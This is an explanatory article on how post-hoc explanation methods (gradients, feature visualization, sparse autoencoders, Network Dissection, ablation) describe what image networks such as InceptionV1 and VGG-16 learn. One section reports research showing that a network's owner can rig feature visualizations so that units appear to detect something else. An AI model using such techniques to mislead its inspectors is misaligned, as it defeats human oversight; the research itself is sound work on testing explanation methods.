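# How post-hoc explanation methods approximate what deep image networks learn

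## What an image network computes and what an explanation must match

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each class it can recognise. These networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals in ImageNet, a yearly competition in classifying photographs. AlexNet had eight trainable layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers, most of them weights. Training set these numbers through many small adjustments that tended to reduce the error on labelled photographs. Someone who has all 60 million numbers can repeat the computation exactly without understanding why the network labelled a given photograph "husky".

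Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to supply the missing account of a finished network without changing it. Their output, perhaps a coloured overlay or a short list of named properties, is much simpler than the network, so every method raises the question of what the explanation has left out and how anyone would know.

### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, such as 0 for black and 1 for white. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, suppose a 3×3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) sits on a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), which is dark except for a bright right-hand column. Each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, for a total of 3. On a uniform patch of any brightness,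 the −1 and the 1 cancel and the sum is 0. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the right.

The filter applies the same nine weights at every position, producing a grid of responses that are large wherever such an edge occurs. A filter and its grid of responses together form a unit, which many papers call a "channel" or "neuron". A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of units. A feature is the property of the image that a unit, or some larger part of the network, responds to. In later layers, a filter has weights for every unit in the layer below, so a 3×3 filter above a layer of 64 units has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. It is much harder to tell from these weights which feature the filter responds to.

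The network then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to the sum, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The mirror-image patch, with rows (1, 0, 0), gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit's output is therefore the same for a reversed edge as for a blank wall. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels, and the list of weights would be a complete explanation.

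Many networks also use pooling, which shrinks the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block of, say, 2×2 responses, so it preserves the presence of an edge but not its exact position. Pooling also widens the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position. The edge filter's receptive field is 3×3 pixels. A second 3×3 layer directly on top has a receptive field of 5×5, or 8×8 with a 2×2 pooling step in between. Units many layers up can respond to most of the image. According to a review by Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, early layers tend to learn edges and lines, later ones textures and patterns, and the last layers before the output parts of objects.

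The final layer combines the features below it into one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes these outputs as approximating probabilities. It matters whether an explanation is about the logit or the softmax output. If the second logit drops from 1 to 0, the first class's output rises from 0.67 to 0.79 although its logit is still 2, so an explanation of that output can count evidence against the second class as evidence for the first.

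The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to rank pixels by influence. For an image I₀ and a class c with logit S_c, the paper replaces the network near I₀ with a linear function,

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where w holds the gradients at I₀, one for each pixel, and b is a constant. The larger a pixel's entry in w, ignoring its sign, the less that pixel has to change to move the score.

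The edge filter shows that gradients are exact for very small changes but can be badly misleading about large ones. Suppose a logit equals twice the filter's response after the ReLU. On the patch with rows (0, 0, 1), the gradient is 2 for each right-hand pixel, −2 for each left-hand pixel and 0 for the middle column, which is twice the filter's weights. On the mirror-image patch, the sum is −3, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gradient is 0 for all nine pixels. No small change to any of these pixels would change the logit, but moving the bright column from left to right would raise it from 0 to 6.

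Many image models of 2025 and 2026 are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute for each image how strongly each patch should draw on every other. A convolutional filter applies fixed weights to a small neighbourhood, whereas a transformer can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its first layer.

### Three things one might want explained

People who ask for an explanation of an image network may want to know which features the network has, which parts of this image drove this prediction, or which human concepts the prediction depends on. Papers divide these questions in slightly different ways. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) separates the network's general notion of a class from the influence of particular pixels in a particular image. Researchers can study the general notion by searching for an input that maximizes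 the class score. Aysel and colleagues sort methods by whether they describe the network in general or a single prediction, and by whether the result is a picture or a set of concepts.

Researchers can study a network's features without considering any particular prediction. Explanations for a single image are usually heatmaps, which score each pixel or region by its contribution to the prediction and overlay the scores on the image. Concepts are properties that people can name and label, such as stripes. They are defined outside the network, and some methods look for them as directions in a layer's activation space.

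It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A network may have a unit that responds to stripes but make little use of it when classifying an animal as a zebra. A heatmap that highlights the zebra's flank does not show whether the network relied on the stripes, the outline or the colour. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a dog with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. They show where in the image the evidence lies but not what the network did with it. A single picture chosen to make the point cannot establish how often such overlaps occur, but it does show why a demonstration that draws the map only for the correct class is weak evidence for a method.

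### Two clinical scales

The findings that doctors record, such as haemorrhages or bony spurs, give medicine a ready-made vocabulary of concepts. Clinicians also use fixed criteria to assign disease stages, which are ordered grades of severity and often the classes a medical network predicts.

A five-step scale grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage that high blood sugar does to the vessels of the retina. A group of 31 people from 16 countries agreed on the scale and published it in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). It condenses the 14 levels of an older research scale, which had proved too complicated for everyday practice, and is now by far the most common in clinics, according to *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022). The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) lists the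 principles behind it as a vocabulary that different kinds of doctor could share and stages that track the risk of the disease becoming more severe.

The other is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade for knee osteoarthritis, which a reader assigns from an X-ray. The table gives the retinopathy criteria as they appear in *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues, 2025) and, for the severe grade, in *Prevalence and risk factors of diabetic retinopathy among Chinese adults*. The knee criteria follow *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016).

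| Grade | Diabetic retinopathy | Knee osteoarthritis (Kellgren-Lawrence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: no abnormalities | None: no narrowing of the joint space, no reaction in the bone |
| 1 | Mild: only microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls) | Doubtful: doubtful narrowing, possible osteophytes (bony spurs) |
| 2 | Moderate: more than microaneurysms, less than severe | Mild: definite osteophytes, possible narrowing |
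| 3 | Severe: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, or definite beading of the veins in two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in one; no sign of grade 4 | Moderate: moderate osteophytes, definite narrowing, some sclerosis (dense bone), possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 | Proliferative: growth of new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the vitreous (the gel that fills the eye) | Severe: large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity of the bone ends |

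Any one of the three signs is enough for severe retinopathy, so two eyes with different damage can share a grade. The knee scale is less precise than it appears in the table. Kellgren and Lawrence named the grades in 1957 and listed the relevant features but, as Kohn and colleagues point out, never specified which features belonged to which grade. Later researchers defined the grades in their own ways, and a survey of cohort studies found five descriptions in use. When two trained readers applied all five to the knees of 3,071 people, grades based on the original description agreed only moderately with those based on the alternatives, with a weighted kappa of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

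A network that grades retinal photographs typically has five logits, one per grade. Conquer and colleagues list both convolutional networks and transformers among the popular designs for this task, and note that most such models train on the grade alone, without marks showing where the lesions are. A network trained this way need not count haemorrhages by quadrant. It may do something equivalent, or it may reach the same grade from other properties of the photograph.

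### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network depends on, and plausibility is how closely it matches what a person expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly separate. They were writing about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

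One image classifier of the 2010s identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the tag, though this would have looked like a fault in the explanation method. Highlighting the horse instead would have looked right to almost anyone but misrepresented the classifier. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such plausible but unfaithful explanations can deceive users about how a model works, and adds that user studies can measure plausibility but not faithfulness.

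Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by judging its quality, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of testing faithfulness by measuring whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

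No explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model it explains. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly treat an explanation as an approximation that loses information, but they call for judging faithfulness by degree, which might differ between tasks or between regions of the input. They add that a model reputed to be interpretable has to pass the same tests as any other.

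Rudin's argument seems right about completeness, but an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily wrong. "The middle column had no effect on the edge filter" is true, though it leaves out most of what the filter does. An explanation that is false about the part it covers is a more serious danger, and it can still agree with the network's outputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simple rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions and still misdescribe the model, which doesn't use race as an input.

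*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the standard view for language models, which is that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers test an explanation's faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in an image network, but those millions of numbers are not a reason that a person could compare with an explanation, so here too researchers mostly rely on proxies.

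Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions, which they do not necessarily endorse. One is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. In the horse example, however, if every horse picture in a set has the tag and no other picture does, a network that relied on the tag would make the same predictions on that set as one that relied on the animal's shape, and a faithful method should explain the two networks differently.

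Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning. Researchers have tested explanation methods against this assumption by adding a constant to every input value and checking whether the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same. Failing the test counts against a method, but passing proves little because the assumption covers all possible images and any test covers only a few.

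Most tests of heatmaps rest on the remaining assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. If so, erasing the parts that a heatmap ranks highest should change the prediction, and erasing the lowest should not. Even the nine-weight edge filter breaks this rule. On a patch with rows (1, 0, 1), its response is 0. Blacking out the right-hand column gives −3, which the ReLU sets to 0, so that column appears irrelevant. But blacking out the left-hand column instead raises the response to 3, all of it due to the right-hand column.

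## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: a low-level feature traced to its weights

The curve detectors of InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs, are among the most closely studied features of any image network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying the network one unit and one connection at a time, as a biologist studies cells. Their group at OpenAI expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. Curves made a good test case because they fall between edges and ears or faces in complexity. Nearly everyone agrees that networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that they detect ears or faces. The curve units are also only a few layers above the pixels, so the group could trace their connections back to the image.

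### From edges to curves

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of colour-contrast filters and Gabor filters, each of which responds to edges at one orientation. The Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite weights. For example, the 3×3 edge filter from the previous section outputs 0 for an edge with the bright side on the left, but a second filter with rows (1, 0, −1) outputs 3 for the same patch. A unit in the next layer that adds the two outputs responds to the edge whichever side is bright. InceptionV1's second layer has many such units, which also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position.

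About a quarter of the units in the third layer respond to longer lines, and a few respond to tiny curves made of short edges. The fourth layer, 3a, has early curve detectors, which still respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. In the fifth layer, 3b, that weak response is gone, and ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Nobody designed these detectors; they formed as training adjusted the weights only to improve the network's image classification.

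### What unit 3b:379 responds to

The researchers studied unit 3b:379 most closely of the ten. Its output after the ReLU is above zero in about 11% of cases across ImageNet. Strong responses are rare and come from images with a clear curve at the unit's preferred orientation. Many of these images showed clocks, so the researchers checked whether the unit was detecting clocks instead of curves. They traced which units in 3a had raised the response and found that the curves were responsible.

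One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The categories were curves, imperfect curves (too flat, for example, or interrupted by an angle), images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Almost all strong responses were to curves. Weak responses were more mixed, and the unit fired on some images that the researcher had labelled as having no curve. Tracing the response back revealed faint curves in many of these images, which led the group to suggest that the unit was better than a person at finding curves. That may be so, but this check could only show that some apparent false alarms were correct, and could not reveal faint curves that both the researcher and the unit had missed.

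Weak responses far outnumber strong ones, so the group also weighted each response by how often it occurs, so that a response of 500 at one position in a thousand counts as much as a response of 5 at one position in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's expected activation, which is its average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. Most of the images that would count as curves produced a weak response or none, at least partly because of labelling errors. A strong response is therefore good evidence of a curve, but a weak response is little evidence for or against one.

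Photographs don't come with measured angles and radii, so the researchers drew their own curves. The best of these raised the unit's response up to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. When they rotated photographs of curves, one unit's response fell as its neighbour's rose. Together the ten units cover most orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones.

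In the same drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see moved the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors fragile and suspected that a search over all the pixels, rather than just angle and curvature, would find worse cases. "Responds to curves" therefore describes the unit's general behaviour well but does not reliably predict its response to a particular image.

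### Reading the weights and rebuilding the detector

After feeding images to a unit to find what it responds to, researchers can examine its weights to learn how it produces that response. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector in layer 3a to a full curve detector in layer 3b with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc matching the curve that the later unit detects, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The early detector adds to the later unit's total whenever it finds a short piece of curve along that arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they lower the total. The pattern of weights rotates from one curve unit to the next, so understanding one of the ten units explains most of how the others work.

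This account simplifies the network in two ways. Each grid is the product of two successive convolutions and ignores a ReLU between them. The network also has many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the account in *Curve Circuits* by building a network of around 50,000 parameters from it. They set the weights by hand so that edges combined into lines and early curves, which then combined into full curves. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to changes of colour and texture.

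A picture of the curve that most excites a unit is compatible with many different mechanisms, whereas an algorithm predicts how the unit will respond to any drawn curve and what will change if someone edits a weight. If the researchers had misunderstood an essential step, the hand-built network would probably have failed. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares the work to explanation in biology, where scientists take a mechanism apart, work out what each part does and put the parts back together in a model. Rabiza concludes from the match between the hand-built and original networks that the account accurately reflects how the original circuit is organised.

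The explanation is convincing because the researchers first found the arcs in the trained weights and then showed that such arcs are enough to detect curves. The match alone could not establish it, since two networks can behave alike for different reasons. Their reconstruction was incomplete in how it handled colour and texture. Later units combine the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, but knowing how a detector works does not tell us how much any class score depends on it.

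### How feature visualization makes a picture

The group also relied on feature visualization, which synthesises an image that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure. It begins with random noise and uses gradient ascent, which means computing how each pixel affects the response, changing all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeating. If f(x) is the unit's response to image x, added up over all positions, each step is

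x ← x + η ∇f(x),

where η is a small step size and ∇f(x) is the list of gradients, one for each pixel. For the 3×3 edge filter, the steps brighten the right-hand column and darken the left-hand one until they reach white and black, while the middle column keeps its original noise. If the noise happens to give a negative sum at the start, every gradient is 0 and the image never changes.

The same method works for a single position, a whole layer or a class. In the paper, raising a class's logit gave better pictures than raising its softmax output, perhaps because suppressing the other classes also raises the softmax output.

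On a deep network, plain gradient ascent usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit but looks like nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add regularisers, constraints that make the image more natural. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, though this also discourages genuine edges. Another randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, write this as gradient ascent on f(r(x)), where f is the unit's activation, x is the image and r is the random change. A third kind uses a separate model of what real images look like. It gives the most lifelike results, but it can be hard to tell which parts of the picture came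 from the unit and which from the other model.

A single picture can also show too little of what a unit responds to. For one unit in layer 4a, the procedure produced an image of eyes and the top of a dog's head. The researchers generated several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responded to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For the curve units, every image showed curves, even with a diversity term.

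### The case against these pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make feature visualization display almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, with a new output unit and a classifier they had trained to distinguish photographs from synthesised images, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. The new unit copied the network's feather output unit when the input was a photograph, and a unit that responds to doughnuts when the input was synthesised. The circuit pushed the unwanted signal below zero, where a ReLU removed it. Feature visualization therefore produced a doughnut for a unit that responded to feathers in every ordinary use.

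Geirhos and colleagues applied the same manipulation to every picture in the last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made units display the Mona Lisa. Another of their methods needed no classifier, because synthesised images usually excite units far more than photographs do. They added components that stayed at zero for photographs and became active only at these extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then gave nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues later manipulated pictures by retraining a network's existing weights, without adding units.

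Most networks have not been rigged, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class, fed it back into the network and compared its activations in every layer with those from photographs. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an image synthesised for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was.

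The paper concludes that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Its evidence is strong for class units, but the experiment tested only visualizations of units in the last layer. The evidence applies less directly to curve units, which have far fewer layers beneath them.

The paper's mathematical argument applies to any layer. Feature visualization finds the input with the highest response, and sometimes the one with the lowest, but this leaves a function's responses to other inputs almost unconstrained. For example, take two functions of a two-pixel image, f = 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂ and g = 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₂, where each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black,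 f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extremes is not enough to guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a new image's response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

This result concerns what can be guaranteed about the synthesised pictures, and it does not show that they usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. The curve studies did this, and their main conclusions would hold without the pictures.

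Even an accurate picture is useful only if people can learn from it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images, except for a control group, which saw none. The references were synthesised images, photographs that strongly activated the unit, or a mixture. Participants then saw two copies of another photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part, and picked the copy that they thought excited the unit more. One square left the unit's response as high as possible, and the other reduced it as much as possible. Guessing would be right half the time.

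People who had seen synthesised images were right about 68% of the time, compared with 66–67% for those who had seen other kinds of reference image and 60% for those who had seen none. The paper's two lead authors, who knew the task well, scored 69% with synthesised images and 73% with photographs. The synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs from the dataset. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The experiment covered units from the 3×3 and pooling branches, but the curve detectors are mostly in the 5×5 branch of 3b, so the result may not apply to them.

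### Units with more than one meaning

Olah and colleagues found that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its synthesised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, but nothing common to all three. Polysemantic units make it much harder to read an algorithm from the weights. If two connected units each respond to five things, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

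The group's explanation is superposition, in which a network stores a feature across several units that also represent other features. For example, a unit in layer 4c detects cars by their windows and wheels. The next layer spreads that unit's signal over units that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car unit.

For example, suppose that two units respond with (1, 0) to a dog, (0, 1) to a piano and (0.7, 0.7) to a car. A later unit can multiply each response by 0.7, add them up, subtract 0.8 and apply a ReLU. It outputs 0.18 for the car and 0 for the dog or the piano alone, so the network has fitted three features into two units. But if a dog and a piano appear together, the responses are (1, 1) and the car unit outputs 0.6 with no car present. The scheme works well only when the features rarely occur together, as Olah and colleagues point out for cars and dogs.

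In this example, the layer represents cars with a direction in its activation space rather than a single unit. Someone who inspected the two units separately would find that one responds to dogs and cars and the other to pianos and cars.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions from a larger network's activations. It takes x, the list of all the units' responses at one position in an image, and approximates it as

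x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of the feature at that position (never below zero), and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many directions as units. Training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. It multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. A larger λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

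In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers. For 3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch, with eight times as many directions as units and λ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations where the earlier researchers had found gaps. InceptionV1 did have detectors for these curves, but they were spread over several units, so researchers who inspected one unit at a time missed them.

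The autoencoder also partly separated the responses of unit 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split the unit mainly into two features that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which supports that suspicion. The change also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the work as an early report based on examples rather than a systematic survey.

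Working on one branch at a time was another limitation. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. In a later autoencoder trained on all of 3b, even the most specialised features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were prominent among these, but many other features were spread across several branches.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers, from 4a to 4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can end up with many dead features, which almost never become active, so Bozoukov used a version that drops the penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position. Most of the 5×5 branches specialised in animals. In 4b and 4c, many of their features responded to animals facing a particular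 way or in a particular part of the image, and in 4d and 4e to particular species. Colour features in 4d were largely in the 1×1 branch. Specialisation was a matter of degree, and one animal feature that Bozoukov assigns to the 5×5 branch had only around 40% of its weight there. These results are also selected examples, but they suggest that a catalogue made one branch at a time would be incomplete in later layers too.

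Both kinds of autoencoder treat each feature as a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that this is the wrong unit for something like a curve, whose orientation varies continuously. Their method groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once, but leaves the directions within an active block free to vary. For example, two directions could store a curve at angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). A unit tuned to angle φ could then compute cos(θ − φ), which is highest when the angles match, falls as the curve rotates away from φ, and is negative when the curve faces the other way. The real curve units behave roughly this way.

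On artificial data with known structure, the block method recovered 93–97% of the variance in each feature, against about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This was a favourable test, because the data followed the method's own assumptions. In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that the curve detectors all draw on one continuous set of activations, more complicated than a circle, in which nearby points stand for similar curves. If they are right, the ten original units and Gorton's additions are samples from a single continuous feature, and the number of curve detectors researchers find depends partly on how many directions their method can use.

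## Object and part detectors in a scene classifier

Network Dissection automatically names every unit in a layer by checking which labelled objects, parts, materials or colours each unit's responses coincide with. It is much quicker than the work on ten curve units, which took a group of researchers months. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Network Dissection*. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to a version of VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and bedrooms. This network has 13 convolutional layers and picks the right scene 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Its training labels named only scenes, not the objects in them, such as trees or aeroplanes.

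### Naming a unit by overlap

The method runs a large set of images through the network and records a unit's response at every position. It then sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of responses exceed in the 2017 version, or the top 1% in the 2020 version. The last layers of VGG-16 produce a 14×14 grid of responses for an image of 224×224 pixels, so the method enlarges the grid by interpolating between neighbouring values. Applying the threshold to the enlarged grid gives a mask for each image that shows where the unit responded strongly.

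The method compares this with masks showing which pixels belong to each concept. In 2017 these came from Broden, a collection of images that people had labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. In 2020 a separate network, trained to outline things in photographs, drew the masks for 1,825 concepts. The score for a unit and a concept is their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask),

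with each count added up over all the images. For example, suppose that a unit responds strongly at 5 pixels in a tiny dataset, that 6 pixels show trees and that 3 pixels are in both masks. The union has 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 pixels, so the IoU is 3/8, or 0.375. If 8 pixels show sky and the unit's mask includes only one of them, the IoU for sky is 1/(5 + 8 − 1), or about 0.08. The method would name this unit "tree".

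Real scores are much lower. Both studies counted a unit as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04. Two masks of equal size reach that score when they share only 8% of their pixels. VGG-16's unit 150, labelled "airplane", scored 0.09. Errors in the concept masks may partly explain the low scores, since the network that drew the masks had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Unit 150 does better at classifying whole images. A threshold on its peak response separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

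Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the names given to units in AlexNet. Raters saw the image regions that most activated a unit and judged whether a name described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, compared with 82% of those written by people, because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

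### What the units matched

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, conv5_3, has 512 units. Together they matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. More units than concepts were matched because several units can match the same concept, as with "airplane" and "head". Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts (25), along with 9 materials and 8 colours. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and most object and part detectors appeared in the fifth.

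The training task also affected which detectors formed. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

### Switching units off

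To find out whether VGG-16 uses these detectors, Bau and colleagues switched units off by fixing their output at zero, without retraining the network. They measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four units that reduced accuracy most when switched off one at a time matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training images and used separate images to measure the effect of removing groups of them, so that units that had seemed important by chance would not inflate the result.

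| Units switched off in conv5_3 | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units therefore carried most of the information that separates ski resorts from other scenes. The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene lowered accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

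An earlier experiment found that units which respond mainly to one class contribute little to overall accuracy, and the researchers warned that studying them might be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that switching off such a unit can still greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Switching off one AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms.

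Almost any damage to a network with 365 classes will noticeably hurt at least one of them, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing single units with removing random mixtures of units. Removing single units did more harm to particular classes. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores alone, which scene would be harmed most by removing that unit. On two copies of AlexNet not used in its training, the classifier was right for 38.7% of units. This is far better than guessing among 365 scenes, so the concepts a unit matches give some indication of what the network uses it for, but not enough to predict its main role in most cases.

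### From "matches trees" to "uses trees"

The switching-off experiments show that VGG-16 uses the output of its tree unit to recognise ski resorts, but not that trees are the reason. The unit's name describes only the responses above a cutoff, the strongest 1%, while later layers receive all of them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that changing the cutoff changes the names. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) blocked different ranges of activation in a network's last feature layer and found that predictions depended on the lower ranges too. Setting a unit to zero removes its weak and strong responses together, so some of the damage may come from losing responses unrelated to trees.

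A fixed threshold can also exclude good detectors. If trees covered 30% of all pixels and every one of a unit's strongest 1% of responses fell on a tree, the IoU would be 1/30, or about 0.033, and the unit would not count as a tree detector.

The method is also limited by its set of labels. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. The unit may also get the nearest available label. For example, the method labeled an AlexNet unit "crosswalk" when a person had described it as responding to horizontal lines. Switching the unit off cannot show which description is better, because the effect on the classifier is the same whatever the unit is called.

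Switching off a polysemantic unit, such as one in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, cannot separate its meanings. Later methods allow names such as "cat OR dog", according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), but switching off the unit still removes its response to both animals. The classes that the network then recognises less accurately can suggest what a unit detects. When Zhou and colleagues removed an AlexNet unit that responds to signs on a white background, the network became much worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, all of which often carry lettering.

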